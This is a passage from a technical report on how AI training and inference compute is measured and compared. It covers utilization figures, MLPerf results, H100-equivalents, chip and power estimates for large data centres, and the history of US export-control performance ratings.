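| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 16,384 H100 | Dense, 405 billion parameters | 989, BF16 | about 40% | 400 |
| O'Brien and colleagues (2025) | 128 H100 | Dense, 6.9 billion | 989, BF16 | 56% | 402 |
| Beam (2026), steady | 6,144 B300 | Mixture of experts, 23.4 of 501 billion active | 2,250, BF16 | 21% | 472 |
| Beam (2026), average | 6,144 B300 | The same | 2,250, BF16 | 18% | 405 |

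On this basis, the B300s were 17% faster than the H100s in steady operation and about equal on average. This is a small gain for a chip with 2.3 times the peak. Memory bandwidth is unlikely to be the main reason, because the B300 has 2.4 times as much as the H100. The type of model probably matters most. The two H100 runs used dense models, which give each chip large matrices and a lot of arithmetic per parameter. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, so its chips had to send tokens to experts and back, wait for the busiest expert and multiply smaller matrices. Reflection also kept the numbers passed between layers in FP32, which doubles the data to move compared with BF16. Reflection's links between racks carry 400 gigabits per second for each GPU, no more than in many H100 clusters, so a faster chip finishes its arithmetic sooner and waits longer for the network.

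The B300 delivered less than the H100 in a later stage, when Reflection trained Beam on longer texts. The median MFU was 13.7% (308 × 10¹² useful operations per second) with texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 7.7% (173 × 10¹²) with texts of up to 512,000. These figures understate the useful work because Reflection does not count the part of attention that involves no parameters. That part was about 2% of the total in pretraining, but it grows quickly with the length of the text.

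Results like Beam's make it risky to estimate training compute from hardware alone. Epoch AI's typical utilization range of 30 to 50% would put Beam's pretraining between 0.8 and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 2.3 to 3.9 times the figure calculated from its parameters and tokens. The EU's hardware-based method has the same problem, since it also includes a utilization figure.

*Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher value than any in the table, up to 57.4% on Google's TPUs with a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. This was the best value in a demonstration of Google's own software, so it is more comparable to Beam's 21% than to its 18%. Software can matter as much as the chip. Ding and colleagues found that one training program, with the best settings they could find, took up to three times as long as another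 on identical hardware.

### Conventions behind an MFU figure

MFU depends on which operations count as useful and which peak throughput goes in the denominator, so O'Brien and colleagues' run could have any of the following MFU values.

| Operations counted per parameter per token | Denominator for one H100 (10¹² FLOP/s) | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 8.32 | 794.5, measured ceiling for matrix multiplication | 70% |
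| 8.32 | 989, rated dense BF16 peak | 56% |
| 6 | 794.5, measured ceiling | 51% |
| 6 | 989, rated dense BF16 peak | 41% |
| 6 | 1,979, rated sparse BF16 peak | 20% |

The paper gives the first two values. The last is unsuitable for ordinary training, but a reader who takes the peak from Nvidia's product page could easily arrive at it. Whether to count attention's parameter-free arithmetic is also a choice, and including it would add two or three percentage points in this run.

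Even the rated dense peak can be ambiguous. Reflection calculated MFU using a peak of 2,250 × 10¹² FLOP/s, but Lockwood's notes list 2,500 × 10¹² FLOP/s for the version of the B300 in Nvidia's GB300 racks, the racks Reflection used. With the higher peak, the steady MFU would be 19%.

The choice of peak used to calculate MFU has a larger effect when training uses FP4. One of Hu's FP4 recipes for an 8-billion-parameter model processed 37,200 tokens per second per GPU. Hu reports this as 86.3% MFU, measured against the BF16 peak, although most of the matrix multiplication ran in FP4. That MFU would equal 22% of the FP4 peak on a GPU whose FP4 peak is four times its BF16 peak, or 14% on a B300, where the ratio is six. By Hu's convention, a run that reached the FP4 peak would have an MFU of 400% on the first GPU and 600% on the B300.

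Hu's denominator puts the BF16 and FP4 versions of the model on the same scale, so the ratio of their MFU values is the actual gain in speed. With a separate peak for each format, a developer who switched from BF16 to FP4 and trained twice as fast would see the MFU fall by half or more. Either choice is valid, but an MFU figure can't show how well a cluster is working unless its denominator is stated. Useful operations per second per chip avoid the second problem, though not the first.

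### MLPerf Training

MLPerf Training, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, avoids both problems by timing a fixed job. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* describes it as a measure of how fast a system trains a model to a target quality. In the closed division, all participants train the same reference model on the same data to the same target, but they choose the chips, how many to use, the software and the number formats. The higher peak throughput of an FP4 run doesn't count in the result, and if the lower precision slows the model's learning, the measured time includes the delay.

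The test jobs are much smaller than real training runs. In June 2026, according to Nvidia, 8,192 GPUs in its GB200 racks completed the test based on Llama 3.1 405B in 7.07 minutes. At their full FP4 speed of about 10,000 × 10¹² FLOP/s each, they could have performed at most 3.5 × 10²² operations in that time, less than 0.1% of what Meta needed to train the model.

Nvidia's Rubin GPUs first appeared in the latest round, version 6.1 of November 2026. NVIDIA (2026) compares them with the B300s in its GB300 racks, using equal numbers of GPUs in each test.

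| Test | GPUs | Speed of Rubin compared with GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | 1,024 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 64 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 72 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion (fine-tuning) | 72 | 1.5 |
| FLUX.1 (image generation) | 72 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion (reinforcement learning) | 64 | 1.4 |
| DLRMv4 (recommendations) | 128 | 1.4 |

Rubin's peak throughput is 1.6 times that of the GB300's GPUs in BF16, more than twice as high in FP4 and 3.5 times as high in FP8. The measured gains are well below the FP4 and FP8 increases, although software for a new chip usually improves over its first year.

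Several of these tests also show how speed changes with cluster size. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that quadrupling the number of Rubin GPUs cut the DeepSeek-V3 test from 16 minutes to about four. The other rows of the next table combine results from different rounds, including a Llama 3.1 405B time that NVIDIA published in November 2025, so software changes may account for part of the differences. Efficiency is the gain in speed divided by the increase in chips.

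| Test and chip | Smaller cluster | Larger cluster | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, Rubin | 256 GPUs, 16 minutes | 1,024 GPUs, about 4 minutes | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Blackwell | 5,120 GPUs, 10 minutes | 8,192 GPUs, 7.07 minutes | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3, GB300 | 1,024 GPUs, about 8 minutes | 8,192 GPUs, 2.02 minutes | 50% |

The DeepSeek-V3 test ran only four times as fast on eight times as many GB300 GPUs. Each chip has less work as a cluster grows, as in the data-parallel example above, and larger steps often need more tokens to reach the same quality. Real training runs are longer and can use larger steps, so they may lose less efficiency. The fastest time in such a test depends as much on the size of the cluster as on the chip. In November, Nvidia and Microsoft each ran the test on 10,240 GPUs, the largest number in the round.

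TPU results are scarce. Google (2026) published ten results in the latest round, some from Ironwood TPUs and some from Nvidia GPUs. Eastmoney's *谷歌云公布了第七代Ironwood TPU的10项测试结果* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes all ten to TPUs, but Google is the better source for its own entries. Eastmoney reports that 640 Ironwood TPUs finished the reinforcement learning test in 18.02 minutes. An automatically generated summary on Nvidia's page gives 10.44 minutes for 1,024 Rubin GPUs.

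The TPUs used about 11,500 chip-minutes and the GPUs about 10,700, a difference of only 8%, although Rubin's FP8 peak is 3.8 times the TPU's. The comparison favours the TPUs because a larger cluster usually loses more of its speed. This kind of training also spends much of its time generating text, which depends heavily on memory. One test is not enough to rank the two chips for pretraining. AMD's results are also limited, because the company submitted only single-server entries until June (AMD, 2026).

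The companies that enter MLPerf tune their systems for the test, often with more effort than an ordinary customer can put in. Ding and colleagues criticise such benchmarks because the published results don't show how much tuning each side did, and a ranking can change once both systems are equally well tuned. A finishing time also doesn't show whether arithmetic, memory or the network limited the speed.

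The tests also change quickly, which makes long-term comparisons difficult. MLCommons (2026) added two in June, and by November only three of the seven tests from a year earlier remained. Finally, the benchmark hardly measures reliability, because the fastest large-model tests finish in a few minutes, while Meta's cluster ran for about three hours between unexpected interruptions and Beam's for about five.

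## How large clusters are counted

Reflection trained Beam on 6,144 GPUs, or 12,288 if each die counts as a GPU. The largest sites hold hundreds of thousands of chips, often of several kinds, so analysts usually convert the counts to H100-equivalents or report the site's electrical power. Companies rarely publish their chip counts, so analysts estimate most of them.

### What counts as one GPU

A Rubin package, like a Blackwell package, contains two large processor dies. In March 2025, Nvidia announced that it would count each die as a GPU and named its planned Rubin rack NVL144. It went back to counting packages in 2026 and now calls the rack Vera Rubin NVL72. Both names refer to a rack with 72 packages and 144 dies. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* also counts packages, listing 72 "Blackwell chips" for the GB200 NVL72, so "chip" can mean a package with two dies.

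Every figure quoted per GPU depends on whether "GPU" means a die or a package. A Rubin package has a dense FP4 rating of 35 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 17.5 × 10¹⁵ for each of its two dies. The FP8 rating of the whole package is also 17.5 × 10¹⁵, so "17.5 petaflops per GPU" could mean either FP4 per die or FP8 per package.

Jensen Huang counted three million Blackwell packages as six million GPUs. Their combined peak 8-bit throughput equaled that of roughly 7.6 million H100s. Someone who mistook the six million for packages would double this figure to about 15 million H100s, which was close to the world total for all AI chips at the time, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

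Google's names for TPU slices, the groups of connected chips that it rents out, are confusing in a similar way. The number in the name is the number of TensorCores, so a v5p-128, with two per chip, has 64 chips, while a v6e-128, with one per chip, has 128. Each v6e chip is also twice as fast in BF16, so the v6e-128 has four times the peak throughput of the v5p-128. A customer who assumed that both had 128 chips would expect only twice the throughput.

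### H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) compares each chip's rated 8-bit speed with that of an H100:

**H100-equivalents = number of chips × 8-bit peak per chip ÷ (1,979 × 10¹² operations per second)**

The divisor is the H100's dense FP8 rating, which SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* also lists. For a mixed fleet, the result is the sum over all chip types.

| Chip | 8-bit peak (10¹² operations per second) | H100-equivalents per chip |
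|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1,299 | 0.66 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,979 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia B300, eight-GPU server | 4,500 | 2.27 |
| Google Ironwood (TPU v7) | 4,614 | 2.33 |
| Nvidia GB200 or GB300, per GPU | 5,000 | 2.53 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17,500 | 8.84 |

The formula's divisor has to be the dense rating, because using the sparse rating on Nvidia's product page, 3,958 × 10¹², would halve every result. "8-bit" can mean either floating-point (FP8) or integer (INT8) arithmetic. Nvidia removed most of the B300's integer hardware, so a B300 counts as more than two H100s in FP8 but only about a tenth of one in INT8.

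The number of H100-equivalents also depends on the server, because the B300 comes in a faster version for Nvidia's GB300 racks and a slower one for eight-GPU servers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* converts 58,300 B300s at Meta's site in Aiken to 147,000 H100-equivalents, which matches the faster version. The slower version would give about 133,000.

Suppose a company owns 60,000 H100s, 30,000 B300s in eight-GPU servers and 10,000 Rubin GPUs. In 8-bit arithmetic, the fleet is worth

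(60,000 × 1,979 + 30,000 × 4,500 + 10,000 × 17,500) ÷ 1,979 ≈ 216,600 H100-equivalents.

Other measures give very different totals for the same 100,000 GPUs. The FP4 row uses the H100's FP8 speed because the H100 has no faster FP4 arithmetic. The memory bandwidth row uses the bandwidth that Nvidia planned in 2025 for Rubin.

| Measure | H100s | B300s | Rubin GPUs | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
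| BF16 speed | 60,000 | 68,300 | 40,400 | 168,700 |
| Memory bandwidth | 60,000 | 71,600 | 61,200 | 192,800 |
| FP8 speed | 60,000 | 68,200 | 88,400 | 216,600 |
| FP4 speed | 60,000 | 204,600 | 176,900 | 441,500 |

The highest total is 2.6 times the lowest. The Rubin GPUs are a tenth of the chips but account for 24% of the fleet's total in BF16 and 41% in FP8. The choice of measure can also change which chip ranks higher. An Ironwood chip is slightly faster than a B300 from an eight-GPU server in FP8, but the B300 is almost three times as fast in FP4 because Ironwood gains no speed from FP4.

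An H100-equivalent measures peak throughput, so it leaves out the losses in a real training run. Beam's cluster comes to about 15,500 H100-equivalents, but in steady operation it performed only as many useful operations per second as about 7,250 of the H100s in Meta's Llama 3 run. Beam's model was harder to train efficiently, so the chips are not the only reason for the gap. Still, a forecast based on the same useful throughput per H100-equivalent as Meta's run would have overstated Beam's speed by a factor of two.

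### Estimating chip numbers from sales

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter but rarely says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI estimates the number by splitting that revenue among types of chip, based on comments in Nvidia's earnings reports, and dividing each part by an estimated average price.

The price per GPU is uncertain because Nvidia negotiates with its largest customers and sells some GPUs inside complete servers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's revenue from the H100 and H200 was about $126 billion through October 2025, excluding versions for China. That would be 4.2 million GPUs at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. Huang gave figures of 4 million GPUs and $100 billion, which imply a price of $25,000. His revenue figure is lower than Epoch AI's estimate, and both of his numbers look rounded.

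For Blackwell, the same method gives 2.54 million packages through October 2025, about 15% below the 3 million that Huang's statement implies. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, because 2.54 million packages would be about 5 million dies, not 6 million. Epoch AI may have set the price too high or assigned too much of the revenue to the older generation.

TPUs require another step, because Google doesn't sell most of them. Epoch AI starts from the AI revenue of Broadcom, Google's partner in making the chips, and subtracts networking products and other customers. For 2024, this leaves $7 to 7.5 billion of Broadcom's $12.2 billion in AI chip revenue. The price of a TPU is then

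**price = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's profit margin).**

An Ironwood chip that cost $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500 at a 60% margin and $10,000 at a 50% margin. Epoch AI's median estimate is $12,000, but one research firm put the price at $8,000. A billion dollars would buy about 83,000 chips at $12,000 each and 125,000 at $8,000, so using the lower price alone could raise the count by half.

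In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based mainly on satellite images of two large sites and guesses about the share of chips those sites held. Amazon then reported that it had "landed" more than 1.4 million, so the estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.8. Amazon's figure is slightly ambiguous, because "landed" could mean delivered or already in operation.

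Estimates vary most for Huawei. SemiAnalysis projected that Huawei would produce about 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and the research firm Bernstein projected 700,000, while the US Commerce Department put the number at 200,000. Epoch AI suspects that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain.

The unit also affects growth rates. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips grew by about 65% from the previous quarter, but the number of H100-equivalents doubled because the mix shifted to more powerful TPUs. The average TPU shipped rose from about 2.1 H100-equivalents in the second quarter to 2.5 in the third.

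Shipments are a poor guide to how many chips are running. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia chips take 1.5 to 6 months after sale to go into operation. Most chips are also hard to locate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that the world had 20.2 million H100-equivalents on March 31, 2026. The data centres that Epoch AI tracks held only 5.2 million of them, or 26%.

### Power in megawatts

Electrical power is often easier to estimate than the number of chips, because cooling equipment is visible from above and companies announce their sites in gigawatts. The usual measure is IT power, the maximum that the computing hardware can draw. Total facility power also includes cooling and other losses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* assumes that total facility power is 1.2 times IT power for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times for others, unless better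 information about a site is available.

The type of chip determines how much computing a megawatt supports. The next table compares sites with 100 MW of IT power, each filled with one type of chip. It uses Epoch AI's estimates of the power needed per chip, including the chip's share of the power for the server and other equipment.

| Chip | IT power per chip (watts) | Chips in 100 MW | H100-equivalents in 100 MW |
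|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,453 | 68,800 | 68,800 |
| GB200, per GPU | 2,090 | 47,800 | 121,000 |
| Trainium2 | 871 | 114,800 | 75,400 |

The site with GB200s has the fewest chips but the most computing capacity. Real sites differ even more. Epoch AI's estimates for October and November 2026 range from fewer than 500 H100-equivalents per megawatt to almost 1,400.

| Site | Main chips | H100-equivalents | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents per MW |
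|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Horinger | Ascend 910C | 81,000 | 170 | 476 |
| Amazon, New Carlisle | Trainium | 818,000 | 1,037 | 789 |
| Meta, Aiken | B300 | 147,000 | 129 | 1,140 |
| Stargate, Abilene | B300 | 1,019,000 | 824 | 1,237 |
| Lake Mariner | Ironwood TPU | 293,000 | 210 | 1,395 |

Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana was the world's largest by power in early November 2026, ahead of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee at 946 MW. Colossus 2 was larger when measured in H100-equivalents. Abilene also had more computing capacity than New Carlisle, with a fifth less power.

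Epoch AI expects a power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Colossus 2, this gives a range of 676 to 1,324 MW. The figures are capacities, so they don't show how much electricity a site uses on an average day.

A power figure can still give a useful estimate of computing capacity when the types of chip are known. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI combines this figure with Nvidia's sales mix and the power each chip needs to estimate about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending and rental prices gives 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less closely for a year earlier, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

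For Anthropic, Epoch AI had to use a 1.4 GW estimate from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, and the mix of chips was less certain. Raising Trainium2's assumed share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers the estimated total from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100-equivalents, a modest change compared with the uncertainty in the power figure.

### Announced, installed and powered chips

A company's announcement may include chips that it has ordered but not received. Chips that have arrived may still lack power, cooling or network equipment. The most useful figure for estimating current capacity is the number of chips that can run now, but reports often mix it with planned numbers.

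In September 2026, Elon Musk, who controls SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), listed the GPUs at its two Colossus sites by stage. The table shows the numbers from 凤凰网's *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026), a Chinese news report, converted at the rates given above.

| Site and chips | Status in late September 2026 | GPUs | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1: 200,000 H100s and 30,000 GB200s | Running | 230,000 | 276,000 |
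| Colossus 2: 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s | Running | 550,000 | 1,390,000 |
| Colossus 2: GB300s | Due that weekend | 220,000 | 556,000 |
| Colossus 2: GB300s | Due by the end of November | 220,000 | 556,000 |
| Colossus 2: GB300s | Due by the end of December | 220,000 | 556,000 |
| Total | | 1,440,000 | 3,330,000 |

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts that site at 1.475 million H100-equivalents on November 27, 2026. This figure measures peak throughput and is equivalent to about 584,000 GB300s. It is close to the 1.44 million GPUs in Musk's list only by coincidence, because Musk's total covers two sites and includes chips that were not yet running.

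On Musk's schedule, Colossus 2 should have had at least 770,000 GPUs by then, or 1.95 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate is about a quarter lower. The schedule may have slipped, or outside evidence may lag behind the installation. Epoch AI's power estimate also implies fewer GPUs than Musk reported. By its own figures for power per GPU, the 550,000 GPUs that Musk described as running in September would need about 1,200 MW, but it estimated only 946 MW in early November.

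Power also helps show whether Musk was counting packages or dies. The full 1.21 million GPUs planned for Colossus 2 would need about 2.7 GW of IT power if they are packages and 1.3 GW if they are dies. *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI* (Winer, 2026) gives the site's power in early December as 1,246 MW and reports Musk's statement that it would roughly double within about 30 days. Doubling would bring it to about 2.5 GW, which fits a count of packages much better than a count of dies.

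In early November, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1,531 MW when completed in 2027, about 40% less than Musk's plan implies for the start of that year.

Winer's headline also predicts that Colossus 2 will have more AI computing capacity than the whole European Union. The comparison uses a count of known AI sites in the EU, which gives a minimum for the EU's capacity because smaller sites and chips in ordinary data centres are easy to miss. Epoch AI's tracking of large sites covered only about a quarter of the world's capacity in March.

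### Huawei's sites

Huawei publishes little about its data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* relies largely on satellite images. It treats a building as operational when construction looks complete and the cooling fans show up in the images with the coloured blurs typical of moving parts. By this method, the site had 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August 2026.

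A building's announced capacity can be well above the number of chips in it. One planned building at Horinger can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerators, but Epoch AI expects it to contain about 76,000, because companies in the surrounding data centre zone reportedly fill only about 76% of their rack space. Epoch AI projects that the building will start operating in February 2028 and bring the site to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

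In early November, Epoch AI also compared Horinger with Colossus 2, then the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity, and concluded that the Chinese site had just 7% as much capacity. Three weeks later, Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents were 5.5% of the new estimate of 1.475 million for Colossus 2. Comparisons between growing sites should therefore give the date as well as the unit.

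Huawei's site in Wuhu shows why identifying the chips matters. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI revised its estimate as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 100,700 | 22,800 |
| Ascend 910B | – | 33,300 |
| Ascend 950PR | – | 33,100 |
| Nvidia H20 | – | 83,600 |
| All chips | 100,700 | 172,800 |
| H100-equivalents | 97,000 | 53,000 |
| IT power (MW) | 199 | 197 |

The number of chips rose by 72%, the number of H100-equivalents fell by 45%, and the power hardly changed. Nearly half of the chips turned out to be H20s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market. Someone who followed only one of these measures would have concluded that the site was much larger, much smaller or about the same size, depending on the measure.

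### Owners, users and training runs

The company that owns the chips is often not the one that uses them. Epoch AI lists both for each large site.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | Anthropic, Cursor, SpaceXAI, Reflection |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |
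| Lake Mariner | Fluidstack | Anthropic, G42 |

Cloud companies own almost all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a ranking by ownership would leave out two of the largest AI developers. Each used more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A ranking by use would list SpaceXAI with only part of the hardware it owns. Adding the owners' totals to the users' totals would count many chips twice.

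An AI developer's total depends on whether it includes the capacity that cloud companies use to run the developer's models for their own customers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models this way. Epoch AI counts this capacity for Anthropic, which pays for it, but not for OpenAI, which historically did not. It estimates that this choice could change a developer's total by 10 to 25%.

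Colossus 2 has 1.475 million H100-equivalents, but its capacity is divided among companies, experiments and customers, with at least four users in total, so one training run does not use all of it. Reflection's pretraining of Beam used about 15,500 H100-equivalents, equal to about 1% of the site's capacity. If one run used the whole site for 90 days at 30% of its peak FP8 throughput, it would perform about 6.8 × 10²⁷ operations, around 2,000 times as many as Beam's pretraining.

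Developers divide their chips between training and inference, and the split can change from hour to hour with demand. A site's total capacity doesn't show how its chips are divided. Total capacity is also a weaker guide to inference than to training, because generating text often depends more on memory and the links between chips than on arithmetic.

### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI introduced a separate measure for inference in November 2026. *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) combines a chip's arithmetic speed with its memory and its communication with other chips. The index uses the GB300 as its unit instead of the H100 (Nexithon Technologies, *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix*, 2026).

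All three factors affect how fast a model can generate text. For every new token, the chips have to read the model's active parameters from memory, along with stored data about the earlier tokens. Reading the parameters once can serve many users at once, but only if the memory can hold the stored data for all of them. Large models also need several chips, which exchange data for every token. An H100 can exchange 450 gigabytes per second with the other GPUs in its server (usually seven), while a GB300 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with the 71 others in its rack.

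Li (2026), in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, applied the index to Epoch AI's data on chip sales. ("Agentic" inference is the work of AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps.) The index grew by a factor of 4.6, while peak 8-bit throughput, the usual measure, grew by a factor of 2.6. Inference capacity per H100-equivalent therefore rose by nearly 80%.

Most of the chips Nvidia sold in this period were Blackwells, which replaced H100s and H200s. Comparing a GB300 with an H100 shows which improvements could explain the gap.

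| | H100 | GB300, per GPU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense FP8 speed (10¹² FLOP/s) | 1,979 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 268 | 3.4 |
| GPUs linked at full speed | 8 | 72 | 9 |

Memory bandwidth rose no faster than FP8 speed, so it can't explain why inference capacity grew faster. The larger memory and the much larger group of linked GPUs are more plausible explanations. Together, they let a rack hold a large model, spread its experts over many chips and serve more users at once. FP4 may also contribute, because it shrinks the parameters and raises the B300's rated speed to three times its FP8 speed.

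Measurements support this explanation. SemiAnalysis reports that a GB300 NVL72 system achieved up to 65 times the inference performance of a well-tuned H100 system when both ran in FP8, far more than the 2.5-fold difference in peak speed. This was the best case, and the advantage is much smaller under conditions that suit the H100.

Inference measurements depend heavily on how many people use the system at once. Nexithon Technologies cites an MLCommons test of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 platform. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system generated about 48,900 tokens per second, or 32 for each user. With five requests, it generated 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each user. Total throughput differed by a factor of 61 on the same type of hardware, so a single index has to assume a particular mix of users, models and speeds.

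The index would probably widen the gap between Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Colossus 2, the newer site, has about five times as many H100-equivalents, but its advantage in inference is likely to be greater than that because it has GB200s and GB300s in large linked racks, while most of the GPUs at Colossus 1 are H100s in small servers.

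## Export rules that rate a single chip

H100-equivalents are an analysts' unit with no legal force. US export law has its own ratings, and a company that wants to sell a fast processor to China must calculate one to see whether it needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency in charge of these controls, states in *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) that such a rating must give each computer a single number, be easy to calculate, be independent of software and be open to government audit.

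The United States has used three such ratings since 1991. All three start from operations per second, but they treat numbers with fewer bits and groups of processors differently.

### Composite Theoretical Performance

From August 1991 to April 2006, exporters calculated a computer's Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP) in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula divided the computer into computing elements, which were typically arithmetic units, and had three steps:

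1. Find each element's rate *R* in millions of operations per second. For floating-point numbers, this was the faster of its rates for addition and multiplication. For integers, it was a third of the addition rate.
2. Adjust the rate for the word length *WL*, the number of bits in each number: **TP = *R* × (1/3 + *WL*/96)**. If an element could handle several lengths, the highest result counted.
3. Add up the elements, starting with the fastest: **CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ**.

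The coefficients C in the last step accounted for the performance lost when processors work together. Each was 0.75 for elements that shared memory. For elements with separate memories, the coefficient fell in stages from 0.75 to 0.30 as the number of elements grew, and slow connections reduced it further.

Suppose a computer has four elements that share memory, each performing 500 million 64-bit floating-point operations per second. The word-length factor for 64 bits is 1, so the CTP is 500 + 3 × 0.75 × 500 = 1,625 MTOPS. If each element could also perform 1,000 million 32-bit operations per second, for which the factor is 2/3, the CTP would rise by a third to 2,167 MTOPS, although the computer would be no faster at 64-bit simulations.

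This became a serious flaw when makers of ordinary processors added instructions for sound and video, which work on short numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) estimates that counting these operations overstated a computer's value for scientific work by up to a factor of two.

### Rising limits and the problem of clusters

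The government had to keep raising the CTP limits because ordinary computers kept reaching them. In September 1993, the Clinton administration freed computers rated at up to 194 MTOPS from restrictions, up from 12.5 (HPC Select News, *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers*, 1993). It also redefined a supercomputer as a machine with at least 2,000 MTOPS. Less than six years later, the White House expected companies to start selling single chips above that level within months (*Export Controls on Computers*, 1999).

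The table shows the levels above which exports to countries such as China and Russia needed a licence.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilian users |
| July 1999 (announced) | 6,500 for military users, 12,300 for civilian users |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 for all users |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years. The last increase more than doubled it from 85,000. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by GAO, Congress's auditing agency, called for a more thorough analysis to justify that increase.

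Export rules also applied to consumer products. Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* describes how Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop exceeded the US limit in 1999. The article gives the limit as one gigaflop (a billion floating-point operations per second), but the law set it in MTOPS. In 2000, Japan restricted exports of the PlayStation 2 under its own law. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*, the trade ministry required permits because the console's image processing resembled that of missile guidance systems. The requirement covered goods worth more than $472, so it applied to anyone taking two of the $376 consoles out of the country.

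Clusters were a deeper problem because the CTP formula did not add up computers on an ordinary local network, so a buyer could link many unlicensed machines into one system. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the licence limit. Government computer experts and industry representatives told GAO that MTOPS had become an outdated and invalid measure. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory said that building a cluster was easier than running one, because the owner had to schedule the work and move the data without a vendor's software.

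Even a perfect formula would not have determined where to set the limit. In 1999 the White House acknowledged that its national security agencies had found no definitive line between militarily useful computing power and the rest. It used availability as its practical test and judged that computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS were too common to control.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

Experts proposed several replacements for CTP after 1999. One was simply to count a computer's processors, and others included memory speed or the speed of connections. The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected them because they were hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers. In April 2006, it adopted Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate export controls, had agreed on four months earlier:

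**APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ**

*R* is a processor's peak rate in trillions of floating-point additions and multiplications per second, counting only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. The weight *W* is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long list of numbers, and 0.3 for any other processor. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT).

The weights roughly accounted for useful throughput. In the government's benchmarks, vector supercomputers typically achieved a much larger share of their peak than other machines did. APP also ignored short numbers, which removed the inflation they caused.

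The practitioner's guide gives several examples. An AMD Opteron processor core running at 2.6 GHz and performing two operations per cycle has an APP of 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156 WT. A server with four such cores has an APP of 0.00624 WT. An Ethernet cluster of these servers has the same APP, however many it contains, because the rules rate only a single server. Cray's XT3 supercomputer used the same kind of core, but its special-purpose network meant that all the processors counted, so a system with 1,024 of them has an APP of 1.6 WT.

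With 1,024 cores, the Ethernet cluster therefore gets 1/256 of the XT3's rating, despite having the same peak speed. The licence limit of 0.75 WT covers only the XT3. The government deliberately concentrated on specialised machines that it could still control, because Chinese clusters of ordinary computers were already among the world's 500 fastest systems.

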